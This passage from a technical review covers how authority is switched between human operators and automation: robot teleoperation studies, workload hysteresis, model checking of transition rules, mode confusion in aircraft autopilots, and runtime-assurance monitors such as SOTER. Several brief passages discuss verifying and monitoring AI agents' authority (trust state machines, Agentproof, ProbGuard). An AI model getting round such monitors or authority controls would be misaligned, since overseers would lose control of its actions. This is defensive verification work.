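The simulation results seem to favour letting both the operator and the switcher change the authority level. However, the operator-only figures came from the same people seven months earlier, so practice may explain some of the gain. When both could switch, the switcher made only 1.3 of the 13.6 changes. The low workload scores may be due as much to reassurance as to anything the switcher did. One participant said that even a completely neglected robot would at least "do something meaningful".

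The advantage disappeared on the real robot. Operator-only switching was significantly faster than manual driving, while the mixed arrangement didn't differ significantly from either. Participants had to find toy victims and hazard signs in three search areas, and some drove closer to a sign to read it. When the switcher detected that the robot had stopped making progress, it turned on autonomous navigation, and the operators, who hadn't finished looking, switched it off again.

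The switch counts fit this account. The mixed arrangement had 6.0 more switches per run than operator-only switching. The switcher made 3.4 of these and operators made the other 2.6, enough to undo about three in four of the switcher's. Runs with more switches by the machine also took longer, perhaps because conflict between operator and switcher wasted time, or because operators who were already struggling triggered the switcher more often.

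After every change, the switcher waited a couple of seconds before it could act again. This dwell time didn't prevent the conflict, because reading a sign takes longer. The wait after an override should therefore last until the operator has finished what they took over to do. Only the operator knows when that is, which favours a latch over a fixed cool-down.

*Sharing but Not Caring* tested another way to avoid the contest by letting the user change the robot's plan without taking over. An earlier version had disappointed users because the robot returned to its own path once they stopped steering, which made them feel they were fighting it. In the new version, users held a trigger and moved a joystick sideways to mark where they wanted the robot to go. The planner then favored routes through that strip of ground, even after they let go.

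Juho Kalliokoski and colleagues compared shared control with a button that switched between manual and autonomous driving. With both, users wore a headset and guided a simulated robot through a forest with pools of toxic waste, with a one-second delay on their commands. In a second experiment, they also had to spot animals. Each experiment had a final sample of 20 people. Shared control was no less efficient than the button, but it didn't significantly reduce workload, although the researchers had predicted it would.

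Finding no difference between the two methods doesn't prove that they are equally good. If 20 people each try both, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about two-thirds as large as the spread of individual differences, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. The comparison also doesn't include a machine that switches authority levels on its own.

### Strain that outlasts the hard stretch

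A system that relieves an overloaded operator also needs a rule for when to hand the work back. Waiting until demand falls may not be enough, because the operator's performance can stay low after the work gets easier. The operator may still be tired, behind with other tasks or catching up on what they missed. Researchers call this lag workload hysteresis, because the operator's state depends on past demand as well as present demand.

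Suppose an operator's strain moves toward the level of demand with a time constant of 60 seconds. After a long time at 0.9, demand drops suddenly to 0.3. A rule based on current demand would return control immediately, while strain is still 0.9. If the operator can take over safely only when strain is below 0.45, the system should wait 60 · ln(0.60/0.15) ≈ 83 seconds. This effect fades, so it is a lag rather than the lasting hysteresis that two thresholds produce, but a rule based on current demand would act too early in either case.

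The evidence that this happens to drivers is mixed. Morgan and Hancock (2011), in *The Effect of Prior Task Loading on Mental Workload*, reported hysteresis in a driving simulator, where drivers' ratings of their workload didn't simply fall when demand fell. Jansen, Sawyer and colleagues (2016) looked for it again in *Hysteresis in Mental Workload and Task Performance*. Their participants drove in a simulator while doing an auditory memory task, and the experimenters changed the frequency of required lane changes from low to high and back.

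Jansen and colleagues predicted an after-effect when demand dropped, but found none in either workload or performance. When demand rose, however, the earlier change did affect rated workload for part of the demanding stretch, though the effect had weakened by the end. Workload hysteresis is therefore a real possibility but not a dependable effect of known size, and these two studies don't provide enough information to set a timer in seconds.

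A designer can still easily allow for the operator's need to recover. The supervising program can keep a record of recent demand, wait briefly after a demanding period, and then offer control back instead of imposing it. An unnecessary wait does little harm if the machine can handle the situation for another minute. Otherwise, the operator has to take over whether or not they have recovered, and the system should have signaled for help sooner.

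## Model checking the transition rules

Experiments with operators can cover only a few situations, but the transition rules are small enough for a computer to check exhaustively. A model checker searches every state that a model of the system can reach. If a required property fails, the checker produces a counterexample, the sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

*Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) compares model checking with ordinary testing on flight-control software for a drone. Two teams worked from the same requirements, and model checking found 12 errors while testing found none. The comparison somewhat favours model checking, because the testers spent only about half as much time and didn't run a comprehensive test programme. Three of the errors were requirements that nobody had implemented yet, and none of the 12 was rated severe enough to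 affect flight safety. But many of them involved rare combinations of failures, which testing is likely to miss.

### The robot as 180 combinations

To model the inspection robot, a designer first divides the possible values of the trust estimate into five ranges at the four thresholds, because the rules depend only on which range the estimate is in.

| Trust estimate | In manual | In shared | In autonomous |
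|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 or less | Stay | Lower | Lower |
| Between 0.30 and 0.45 | Stay | Stay | Lower |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | Count toward a raise | Stay | Lower |
| Between 0.55 and 0.70 | Count toward a raise | Stay | Stay |
| 0.70 or more | Count toward a raise | Count toward a raise | Stay |

Suppose a raise needs three qualifying readings in a row, while a lowering needs only one. The model then has three levels, a counter that can be 0, 1 or 2, five trust ranges, an override that is on or off, and a fault that is present or absent. That makes 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 180 combinations. At each reading, the model applies the first of these rules that fits:

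- If the override is on, go to manual and set the counter to 0.
- If the estimate is low enough to lower the level, or the robot is autonomous and has a fault, go down one level and set the counter to 0.
- If the estimate is high enough to raise the level and there is no fault, add one to the counter. On the third such reading in a row, go up one level and set the counter to 0.
- Otherwise, keep the level and set the counter to 0.

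The checker starts with the robot in manual and the counter at 0. The three inputs (estimate, override and fault) have 20 possible combinations, so there are 20 starting states. In each round, the checker applies the rules to each state, combines the resulting level and counter with all 20 input combinations, and keeps any new states. Each of the first six rounds adds 20 states, bringing the total to 140, and the seventh adds none. The other 40 combinations of level, counter and inputs can't occur, because they have a counter of 1 or 2 in autonomous, where there is no higher level to count toward.

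The inputs can take any value at any reading. The estimate can jump from the highest range to the lowest and back, and the operator can press the override at any moment. A bad state that is unreachable under every sequence of inputs is also unreachable under the sequences that really occur, so the designer doesn't have to predict how steam, sensors or people will behave. Assuming that the estimate moves by at most one range per reading would exclude the sudden drop from 0.90 to 0.20 when the robot enters the steam.

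Tests can only check the histories that somebody thinks to generate. Shihab and colleagues report that tests from the first generator for their rule, TRAP, found no condition in which an agent's history affected its authority. An exhaustive search then showed that agents could arrive at the tested conditions still holding level 3, a case the generator had never produced. A better generator produced the three-level gaps described earlier. The search also showed that only 13 of TRAP's 18 combinations of level and counter can occur in its simulator.

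### Properties in temporal logic

A checker needs the required properties in a precise language, usually temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G p means that p holds at every step from now on, F p that it holds at some step, and X p that it holds at the next step. The formula p → q means "if p, then q", and ¬p means "not p". These operators describe a single run of the system. Designers add A for "on every path" and E for "on at least one path" to describe all its possible futures.

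| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| An override gives manual at the next step | G (override → X manual) |
| Manual never jumps to autonomous | G (manual → X ¬autonomous) |
| A fault never coincides with a raise | G (fault → ¬raise) |
| Autonomous can always be regained | AG EF autonomous |
| Ten readings never contain more than six changes of level | G (changes ≤ 6) |

Here "raise" means a step from manual to shared or from shared to autonomous. All five properties hold for the rules above, but a small mistake in the rules can violate them. Suppose the designer omits "and there is no fault" from the rule for raising, thinking that the rule for lowering already handles faults. The checker would then return a short counterexample in which the robot starts in shared control with a fault and an estimate of 0.75, and moves up to autonomous after three readings. It moves back down at the next reading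 because of the fault, and the cycle repeats, with five changes of level a second.

Miller and colleagues show a similar error in the control logic of a microwave oven. The property required the door to be closed whenever the oven was cooking. The checker found a three-step sequence in which the door opens and cooking continues, because the transition that counts down the remaining time had priority over the one that stops the oven. Swapping the two priorities fixed the error.

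The formula AG EF autonomous means that from every reachable state, at least one path leads to autonomous. Checking it detects accidental latches, which are states that the robot can enter but never leave. In this model, seven readings are always enough to regain autonomy, one to leave the override and six to climb two levels. However, this result is less reassuring than the others. A check with free inputs can prove that something never happens, but not that something desirable remains possible in practice, because the checker may choose a path on which the estimate rises to 0.70, while a real estimate might never do so. In the earlier example of positive feedback, the estimate settled at 0.50 in shared control, so the robot stayed there forever.

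Checking the limit on changes requires extra memory, because none of the 180 combinations includes the number of changes that have occurred. The designer adds a timer that runs for ten readings and a counter for the changes during that time. The timer can start at any reading, so the check covers every stretch of ten readings. With 11 timer values and eight counter values, the model grows to 15,840 combinations.

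A limit of five changes in one second would fail, because if the system starts in autonomous mode, the estimates 0.20, 0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.20 produce six. Over longer periods the worst case is five changes a second, no better than the average for a single noisy threshold, because the hysteresis band can't prevent a change when the estimate jumps across it. Guaranteeing a lower limit requires adding a dwell time or a cool-down.

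A property can also hold and still be too weak. The override does give manual at the next step, but if the override is a button that the operator presses once, the robot can return to shared control three readings later. The designer should have required the robot to stay in manual until the operator hands control back. Temporal logic has an operator for this, U for "until":

G (override → X (manual U handback))

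In its standard form, p U q also requires q to happen eventually, so this formula would fail if the operator never handed control back. The designer needs the weaker form, which lets manual control continue forever. Miller and colleagues warn that there is no good test for whether a list of properties is complete.

A program can also check many such properties while the system runs. *Agentproof* (2026) checks workflows for AI agents and includes simple monitors for rules whose violation always shows up after a finite number of steps. All 15 practical safety policies in its evaluation were rules of this kind. For the robot, a monitor could detect a violation of any property in the table except the one about regaining autonomy, because watching one run can't show that every other possible future would also have failed to restore it.

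### A slow decline under TRAP

TRAP lowers an agent's authority only when its readiness score falls by more than 0.10 between two readings. A reasonable requirement is that if readiness stays below the lower edge of the agent's present level, the level eventually falls:

G (G below → F lowered)

This counterexample starts at level 4, whose lower edge is 0.65, and readiness falls by 0.05 at each reading.

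| Reading | Readiness | Level that matches readiness | Level held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.31 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0 | 4 |

If readiness then stays at 0.16, the agent keeps level 4 forever. A counterexample to an "eventually" property must end in a loop like this, because after any finite number of readings the level might still fall at the next one. A checker would probably return a less extreme loop, in which readiness falls from 0.65 to 0.64 and stays there. Checking whether the held level can ever be four above the level that matches readiness gives a more alarming result, and falls of 0.10 produce that gap in only five readings.

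A fallback of the kind that Shihab and colleagues suggest would lower the level by one after three readings in a row below that level's lower edge. Adding it to the program requires a second counter, which triples the combinations of level and counter from 18 to 54. The requirement then holds with a time limit, because the level falls by the third low reading at the latest. If readiness settles, the level held is no higher than the matching level within 12 readings, because going from level 4 to level 0 takes at most three readings per level.

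In the decline above, the agent is now never more than one level too high, but the general guarantee is weaker. If readiness falls by 0.10 at each reading, just too slowly to trigger the immediate lowering, the agent can briefly be three levels too high. Lowering the agent's authority straight to the matching level, instead of by one level, would reduce this to two.

The fallback still has a gap. If readiness repeats the values 0.65, 0.55 and 0.45, every third reading reaches the edge and resets the count. The agent then keeps level 4 indefinitely, even though the average readiness of 0.55 matches level 3. Requiring three low readings out of the last five would close this gap. Finding out how often noise would trigger the fallback, or how much it would delay recovery, would take simulations or measurements.

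### What the Ericsson theorem proves

Sharma and colleagues give written proofs, not a model check, for Ericsson's trust state machine. They define the machine as safe if every move it makes is one of its ten allowed transitions. They prove this by listing the transitions out of each state and noting that the machine ignores any event that doesn't match one, so no other move can occur.

This is true of any state machine that works as specified. If a designer added a transition from Revoked straight to Trusted, that transition would be allowed and the machine would still count as safe. The proof also leaves out the guards, so it would still hold if every guard were always true and a tool with a trust score of 0 could regain full authority.

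The paper's own requirement is much stronger. It forbids any sequence of inputs that takes a tool from a restricted state to an unrestricted one without sufficient evidence of trustworthiness. The theorem can't establish that the machine meets this requirement, because that depends on the guards.

A more substantive theorem in the paper shows that a Trusted tool needs at least three transitions to reach Revoked, though a reader can also see this in the diagram. The 28-hour minimum for those transitions is less reliable, because a policy change overrides the dwell times and the re-evaluation that follows can take a Trusted tool to Revoked in one pass. A model checker would return this as a counterexample if its model included policy changes.

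Re-evaluation can also restore authority too quickly. With automatic recovery switched on, a single pass moves a Restricted tool with a score of 80 or more to Trusted, apparently without waiting for the usual 14 days free of anomalies. The tool passes through Monitored, as the design specifies, but spends no time there.

Sharma and colleagues also claim that after re-evaluation every tool's state matches its score under the new policy, and that their proof covers all cases. The four main states and the five score ranges between the default thresholds give only 20 cases, few enough to check by hand. The claim fails in six of them, even with automatic recovery on. Four involve Revoked tools, which the algorithm deliberately leaves to the operator. The other two are Trusted tools with scores from 70 up to 80 and Restricted tools with scores from 50 up to 70. The formula assigns both groups to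 Monitored, but the algorithm does not change their state.

For the Trusted tools, the algorithm is arguably right and the claim wrong. A score of 75 lies inside the hysteresis band between Trusted and Monitored, where the correct state depends on the tool's history, so no formula that uses only the score can determine it.

Sharma and colleagues leave model checking to future work. *Anumati* (2026) model-checked a seven-state machine that tracks whether one AI agent has accepted another's policy. All nine properties held in every reachable state with up to three policy updates, two changes in capabilities and four recorded events. The check did not cover larger numbers.

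### Adding clocks

Modeling a 60-second dwell time with a counter at ten readings a second would take 600 values and increase the number of combinations from 180 to 108,000. A designer can instead use a timed automaton, which is a state machine with clocks that run continuously. Transitions can reset a clock or depend on its value. The checker can group clock values that satisfy the same comparisons, so it doesn't have to store each one separately.

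UPPAAL is a widely used checker for timed automata. Suppose the robot must never drive alone for more than half a second after its estimate falls to 0.55 or less. A clock y starts when the estimate reaches that range. UPPAAL writes AG as A[] and compares clocks with whole numbers, so the query, in tenths of a second, is:

A[] (autonomous and low) imply y <= 5

The query fails if every level has a 60-second dwell time. In the counterexample, the estimate drops just after the robot enters the autonomous level, and the robot has to stay at that level for almost a minute. If the delay applies only to increases in level, the query can hold, but the model must also force the robot to lower its level. A guard in a timed automaton permits a transition but does not force it, so the designer has to add an invariant, which limits how long the automaton may stay in a state. Without one, the checker will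 report a run in which the robot could lower its level but never does.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) uses a different timed method for an inspection robot that works around radiation. It translates a three-mode safety controller into a formal language and checks whether a specification allows all of the controller's timed behaviour. If the radiation dose exceeds a critical threshold, the robot enters an emergency mode, where it stops and waits for someone to recover it. Since it can't leave this mode by itself, a check like AG EF patrol would fail. The latch is deliberate, so the designer would instead check that the robot never leaves the mode by itself.

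### Adding probabilities

With free inputs, the robot can change level six times in a second. Calculating how likely that is requires a probabilistic checker, such as PRISM, and a probability for each transition, which the designer has to supply. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) explains PRISM's query language, in which P stands for probability and F<=k means "within k steps".

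Suppose the designer counts two or more false lowerings in an hour as chattering and wants its probability to be below 1 percent. An hour contains 36,000 readings, so the query is:

P<0.01 [ F<=36000 lowerings=2 ]

where "lowerings" is an added counter that stops at 2. Take a robot that starts in autonomous, with an estimate that averages 0.70 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, as in the earlier noise calculation. With a lowering threshold of 0.55, the probability is about 0.005 percent and the query holds. With a threshold of 0.58, it is about 32 percent and the query fails.

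These figures depend on the assumed noise. If glare affects many readings in a row, the model needs another variable for whether glare is present, along with the probabilities that glare starts and ends. Without these, PRISM would compute precise figures for a model that doesn't match the real system.

A model can also mix probabilities with free choices. The designer might give the sensor noise a probability distribution but leave the override free, because nobody knows how often the operator will use it. PRISM calculates the highest probability of chattering across all possible patterns of overrides. Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain that a property that sets a limit on a probability holds only if the limit is met however the choices are made.

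The same tools can search for the best rule instead of checking a given one. This is much harder if the rule can't observe the system's real state, as when it has only a noisy estimate of the robot's reliability. When the modeled task has no time limit, no algorithm can solve every such problem, so the tools calculate upper and lower bounds on the answer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes ProbGuard, a system that uses probabilistic checking to limit how likely an AI agent is to enter an unsafe state.

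### Ranges, model size and code

Dividing the estimate into ranges at the thresholds keeps everything the robot's basic rules use but discards how quickly the estimate changes. The model therefore allows the 46-second cycle in the steam, along with thousands of other sequences, but can't predict which one the steam will cause. It also allows unrealistic behaviour, such as an estimate that jumps from 0.20 to 0.80 and back five times a second.

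A model of TRAP has to store the readiness score itself, for example in steps of 0.01, and not only the level it falls in. A fall from 0.66 to 0.61 crosses the edge of a level but is too small to trigger a lowering, while one from 0.79 to 0.66 is large enough even though it crosses no edge. If the designer stored only levels and assumed that every crossing triggered a lowering, the model would hide the slow decline completely.

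Such detail quickly increases the number of states in a model. The microwave's logic has only three modes and three yes-or-no inputs, but two whole numbers that each range from 0 to 639 bring the total to 9.8 million states. Two independent inspection robots with 180 states each have 32,400 combined states, and ten have about 4 × 10²².

Symbolic checkers can handle much larger models because they use logical formulas to describe whole sets of states instead of listing them one by one. Miller and colleagues used one on software that manages an aircraft's cockpit displays. The software's largest component had 1.5 × 10³⁷ reachable states. They checked 563 properties and found 98 errors in early versions. That software used only yes-or-no values and short lists of options. They also checked a drone component that used many decimal numbers, which they had to convert to whole numbers, losing precision.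 The checker could still find errors in that component, but it could not prove there were none.

Even a complete check applies only to the model. If the robot's code uses "greater than" where the model has "at least", or evaluates the rules in a different order, the proof no longer applies to the robot. The model also assumes that an override arrives by the next reading, but a radio link can delay or lose it. Miller and colleagues' tools can generate the code from the checked model, which removes many copying errors but does not prevent delayed or lost overrides.

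"Verifiable" can also mean less than fully checked. In *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement*, Agbedo and Qu (2026) test a "machine-verifiable" procedure for changing security policies. They use the term to mean that a program can check the conditions and records of each transition, not that anyone has proved the whole system correct. In one of their 36 scenarios, the program refused a change and left no entry in its audit record.

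For AI agents, model checking can cover the rules that grant and remove authority, but not the agent's reasoning. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes this division and lists properties to check, including that nothing runs without authorisation and that repeated attempts eventually stop. An agent can satisfy both properties and still make a bad decision with the authority it has.

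## Adding the human and the physical system to the proof

The inspection robot can drive off a ledge even if its transition rules pass every check. The operator may believe that the robot is at a different authority level than it is, or the robot may lower its level too late to stop. To find such failures, the designer has to add the operator's beliefs and the robot's motion to the model.

### The machine and the operator's picture of it

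People operate a machine using a mental model, a simplified picture of how it behaves. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) represents the machine and the mental model as two state machines and runs them on the same inputs. A program then searches for any sequence of events after which the two no longer match.

His example is the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. Its pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, for instance at a fixed vertical speed. A separate setting, altitude capture, ends the climb at a chosen altitude. In a NASA simulator study, one crew armed capture for 5,000 feet and began to climb. Close to that altitude, the autopilot switched to a pitch mode that levels the aircraft off, and disarmed capture because the new mode had replaced it. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the vertical speed. That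 cancelled the levelling-off mode, and with capture disarmed, nothing remained to end the climb. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500, after the captain intervened. The only sign that capture was off was that a display window had gone blank.

Rushby's mental model contains a single belief, that capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot switches it off. The search took 0.24 seconds to find the captain's surprise:

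| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects the climb to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

Leveson and Palmer, who had analysed the same case by hand, suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude. Rushby tried this repair and found two more surprises. Selecting altitude hold during the climb now disarmed capture, and pressing the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off disarmed capture but didn't stop the manoeuvre. After he fixed both, the search covered all seven states of the model and found no disagreement.

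The repaired autopilot could still chatter. Capture now stays armed, so if the pilot selects vertical speed near the chosen altitude, the autopilot can switch straight back to levelling off. Leveson and Palmer warned that their repair might need hysteresis for this reason. Rushby's search can't detect the problem, because the pilot expects the climb to end and it does.

For the inspection robot, the method would find the early return to shared control after an override without anyone first thinking of the "until" formula. The operator probably believes the robot will stay in manual until they hand control back. Comparing the rules with this belief gives a counterexample only four readings long.

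Rushby argues that testing a design against a plausible belief, such as one suggested by training material, is enough to find designs that make errors likely. He doesn't claim to know what any particular pilot believes, or that his model matches the real autopilot. His argument seems right for finding errors, but finding none is much less informative, because a real operator may hold a belief that nobody tested. The method also doesn't consider whether the operator has any attention to spare.

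### Operators who make mistakes

The same search can include an operator who forgets. Rushby added a rule that may flip the pilot's belief at any moment, which produced many mismatches between that belief and the machine's state. He then added a light that shows whether capture is armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. The search then finds no errors if belief and state have to match only just after the pilot acts. The light therefore protects a forgetful pilot only if the pilot remembers to check it.

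Matthew Bolton and colleagues generate mistakes more systematically. They start with a description of how the operator should carry out a task, then let the simulated operator skip an action, repeat it or replace it with another. The designer sets a maximum number of mistakes, because the number of combinations grows quickly. If each of ten actions can go wrong in three ways, there are 30 ways to make one mistake, 405 ways to make two and 3,240 ways to make three. The search can show that no single mistake sends the robot over the ledge, but not how often people make each mistake.

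A model can also include an automated teammate. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, review NASA-funded research on electric aircraft that take off vertically. One team translated an automated co-pilot, written in a framework for modelling cognition, into the language of a model checker and verified selected safety properties. The co-pilot also learned how large a sensor error had to be before the pilot wanted an alert. The learned preferences settled after about 35 trials, but the pilot's responses were scripted, and different starting values could have led to different thresholds. Neogi and colleagues warn that designers have little research to help them predict the effects of changing the roles of human and machine.

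### Putting probabilities on a handover

A designer needs to know whether a possible failure is common enough to matter. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, used the probabilistic model checker PRISM to study a robot that hands a table leg to a person. The robot should let go only if the person is looking at the table leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The model has nine modules and about 300 lines of code. Four modules describe the person, four describe the robot and its sensors, and one keeps time.

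Webster and colleagues had no measurements, so they assumed as a first estimate that each of the three sensors is right 95 percent of the time. They set two alternative targets for successful handovers, 95 percent for a factory and 60 percent for a laboratory.

If the sensors' errors are independent, all three correctly recognise a ready person in 0.95³, or 86 percent, of checks. One check would therefore meet the laboratory target but not the factory target. The robot in the model keeps checking until time runs out, and two checks raise the figure to 98 percent.

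Repeated checks also make the robot more likely to let go too early. Suppose the person is looking at the object and has a hand on it but isn't pulling yet. The chance that the pressure sensor is wrong while the other two are right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.5 percent per check. Over ten checks it reaches 37 percent. The success rate for a typical handover doesn't show this danger, because the person in the model is always ready. Webster and colleagues therefore separately require that the robot not let go if the person isn't ready.

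Webster and colleagues compared the model's success rate with results from a more detailed simulation and from experiments with the real robot. A success rate is more useful here than a yes-or-no result, since two models can both pass a requirement while predicting quite different behaviour. The first comparisons exposed discrepancies, and they revised the models until all three methods agreed. This agreement is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made in advance, because the modellers had already seen the results they needed to match.

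People in the model could also behave less predictably. In *Towards Better Trust in Human-Machine Teaming through Explainable Dependability*, Bersani, Camilli and colleagues model a hospital robot that escorts patients and follows a doctor. A patient told to walk may refuse, with a probability that depends on whether the modeller has labelled them dutiful, obedient or disobedient. Walking tires patients at a rate that depends on their age and health. Bersani and colleagues argue that so many uncertain human factors rule out an exhaustive search, so they estimate the chance of success from a limited number of simulated runs.

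They then simulated 1,000 combinations of settings and trained classifiers on 800 of them to predict failure during a mission. On the other 200, the best classifier scored 0.87, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 87 percent of the time. But because the successes and failures came from the simulation, the score measures how well the classifier reproduces the model, not how well either predicts what patients do.

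### Designing the help around a required success rate

A designer can also start from a required success rate and calculate how much the machine has to intervene. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, do this for a wheelchair that has to reach an exit without hitting a moving obstacle. They describe the user as a set of probabilities, one for each possible command in each situation. The machine has its own set, and the blending formula averages the two sets because commands such as "up" and "right" can't be averaged into one command.

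The method looks for combined probabilities that reach the required success rate while staying as close as possible to the user's own. It tries a limit on the largest change, checks whether any solution exists within that limit, then raises or lowers it. About ten rounds are enough to find the smallest change to within 0.001.

Suppose the wheelchair comes to a junction where the short route succeeds 70 percent of the time and the long route 98 percent. The user picks the short route with probability 0.80, so the overall success rate is 76 percent. To guarantee a 90 percent success rate, the combined probability of taking the short route can't exceed 0.286. If the human's share is 0.3, the machine can choose the short route with probability at most 0.065. A share above 0.36 would make the guarantee impossible, because the user's preference alone would push the combined probability over the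 limit.

The guarantee depends on the 0.80 figure. If the user starts to pick the short route every time, perhaps because the wheelchair has always kept them safe, the success rate falls to 88 percent and the guarantee fails. The proof is still correct for the behavior it assumes, but the user no longer behaves that way.

Cubuktepe and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the commands of five people in the wheelchair task and three in a similar task with drones. They calculate that 1,060 demonstrations keep the error in the success rate to at most 0.05 with 99 percent confidence. Halving the error would take four times as many demonstrations. The formula assumes independent samples, but successive commands during one drive are usually related. Even a large number of commands from one person provides little information about the next user, or about the same user a month later.

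The designer can keep updating the estimate as new commands arrive. But each update changes the machine's help, and the user may adapt to that change. The theorem covers a user whose behavior is fixed, so it doesn't show that this process settles.

### Why trust is hard to check

One way to represent a changing user is to make the user's choices depend on trust. Xiaowei Huang and Marta Kwiatkowska developed a logic for this purpose that adds beliefs, goals and intentions to probabilistic temporal logic. For example, a designer could use it to require at least a stated probability that the operator will eventually trust the robot to finish its task.

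Checking such a requirement is hard because the operator can't directly see how reliable the robot is. Their belief about its reliability depends on everything they have observed. That belief affects whether they intervene, which affects what they observe next. After 100 tasks that each succeed or fail, there are about 10³⁰ possible histories. No algorithm can check every requirement in the full logic, so Huang and Kwiatkowska identify restricted versions that an algorithm can check.

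The tally of successes and failures described earlier is one useful restriction. If trust depends only on the two totals, up to 100 tasks produce just 5,151 combinations. But the order of events then has no effect on trust in the model, which excludes any lasting effect of first impressions.

### Where the machine can still stay safe

Physical motion adds constraints that the transition rules don't contain. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combined model checking with simulation so that each could make up for the other's weaknesses in finding automation surprises. A designer can also calculate directly which physical states are safe.

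Suppose the inspection robot is heading for a ledge at speed v. It takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a rate a, so it needs a distance of

v·t + v²/(2a)

A robot that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 0.40 metres to stop from 0.5 metres per second, and 1.3 metres to stop from 1 metre per second. If it is 0.3 metres from the ledge at the lower speed, it is still on the floor, but no command can stop it in time. The safe region consists of all combinations of distance and speed from which the robot can still stop before the ledge. For more complicated machines, engineers calculate such a region by starting from the forbidden states and working backwards in time, a method called reachability analysis.

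A human at the controls makes the calculation harder because the result depends on what the human does. In *Reachability-based abstraction for an aircraft landing under shared control*, Matni and Oishi calculate three regions for a landing aircraft, each based on a different assumption about the pilot.

| Region | Assumption about the pilot |
|---|---|
| Safe | Gives the worst possible commands, within a quarter of the permitted range |
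| Marginally safe | Gives no commands |
| Recoverably safe | Gives exactly the right commands |

Each region lies inside the next, so an aircraft that drifts out of the safe region normally passes through the other two before it becomes unrecoverable.

Matni and Oishi apply this to the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya. During the approach, the crew accidentally triggered a go-around, an automatic climb away from the runway. Unaware of this, they pushed the nose down to continue the landing. Their commands overrode the autopilot's control of the elevators, the small control surfaces on the tail, but the autopilot kept moving the larger stabiliser to raise the nose. When the crew gave up on landing and pulled up manually, the elevators and stabiliser both raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed too steeply and stalled.

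In the model, the autopilot tilts the flight path up by 10 degrees while the crew push it down by 13.3, which leaves a descent of 3.3 degrees. This state is safe in the mode where pilot and autopilot oppose each other. When the crew select manual control, the same state becomes only marginally safe, although the aircraft's motion hasn't changed. If they then command a climb of 6.65 degrees, the total reaches 16.65, which exceeds the model's limit of 13.3.

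A guard on a change of authority has to check that the present state is safe at the new level as well as the current one. For example, an inspection robot beside a ledge could be safe under autonomous control but unsafe under manual control if its last joystick command still points toward the edge.

The size of the safe region depends heavily on the quarter-range assumption. A quarter of 13.3 degrees is about 3.3, so the command that causes the stall is twice as large as the safe region allows for. Assuming the full range would cover that command but might leave almost no safe states. Matni and Oishi note that if an earlier landing study had treated the pilot as an arbitrary disturbance, the resulting advice would have been never to land. Their model also combines the A300's mode logic with aerodynamic data from a DC-8, so it illustrates how the accident could develop but does not reconstruct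 it exactly.

### Hysteresis in space

Runtime assurance monitors a complicated controller while it runs and replaces it when necessary, so the designer doesn't have to prove in advance that it is safe. In the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller without a safety proof normally runs the system, and a monitor switches control between it and a simple controller that has been proven safe.

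Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, built a programming framework for robots around this idea. Many earlier designs specified only when the safe controller takes over. SOTER also specifies when to give control back. Its monitor runs once every Δ seconds and applies this rule:

- if the advanced controller is in charge and any possible command could take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ, switch to the safe controller;
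- if the safe controller is in charge and the robot is inside a smaller, safer region, switch back to the advanced controller;
- otherwise, keep the present controller.

This is the two-threshold rule with position in place of a trust estimate. Suppose the inspection robot moves at no more than 0.5 metres a second and can stop almost instantly, and the monitor runs every half second (Δ). The robot could cover 0.5 metres in 2Δ, or one second, so the safe controller takes over 0.5 metres from the ledge. If the advanced controller gets control back only at 0.8 metres, the hysteresis band is 0.3 metres wide.

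The proof covers the robot's motion from one check to the next. If the robot is just over 0.5 metres from the ledge at one check, the advanced controller stays in charge. Even if that controller drives straight at the ledge, the robot is still more than 0.25 metres away at the next check, when the monitor switches controllers. The safe controller may need up to another half second to act, by which time the robot may have covered almost all of the remaining distance but won't have fallen. From then on, the proof for the safe controller applies. Returning control is safe because the robot needs at least 2Δ to reach danger from the smaller region, whatever the advanced controller does. The only thing Desai and colleagues have to prove about the advanced controller is that its commands stay within a known range.

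A hysteresis band in space gives a stronger guarantee against chattering than a band on a trust estimate, because a robot can't jump across it. At half a metre a second, the robot needs at least 0.6 seconds to cross a 0.3-metre band, so the advanced controller keeps control for at least that long. A trust estimate can jump across its band, for example by falling from 0.90 to 0.20 between two readings.

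The safety proof doesn't require a band, though. For their drone's obstacle avoidance, Desai and colleagues defined the smaller region as exactly the set of states that don't trigger a switch away from the advanced controller, so the two thresholds coincide. The advanced controller is then guaranteed to keep control only until the next check. Their battery monitor has a wide band. It lands the drone when the remaining charge might soon be too low for a safe landing, and returns control only above 85 percent. If landing needed 15 percent and the drone could use another 2 percent within 2Δ, the band would run from 17 to 85 percent.

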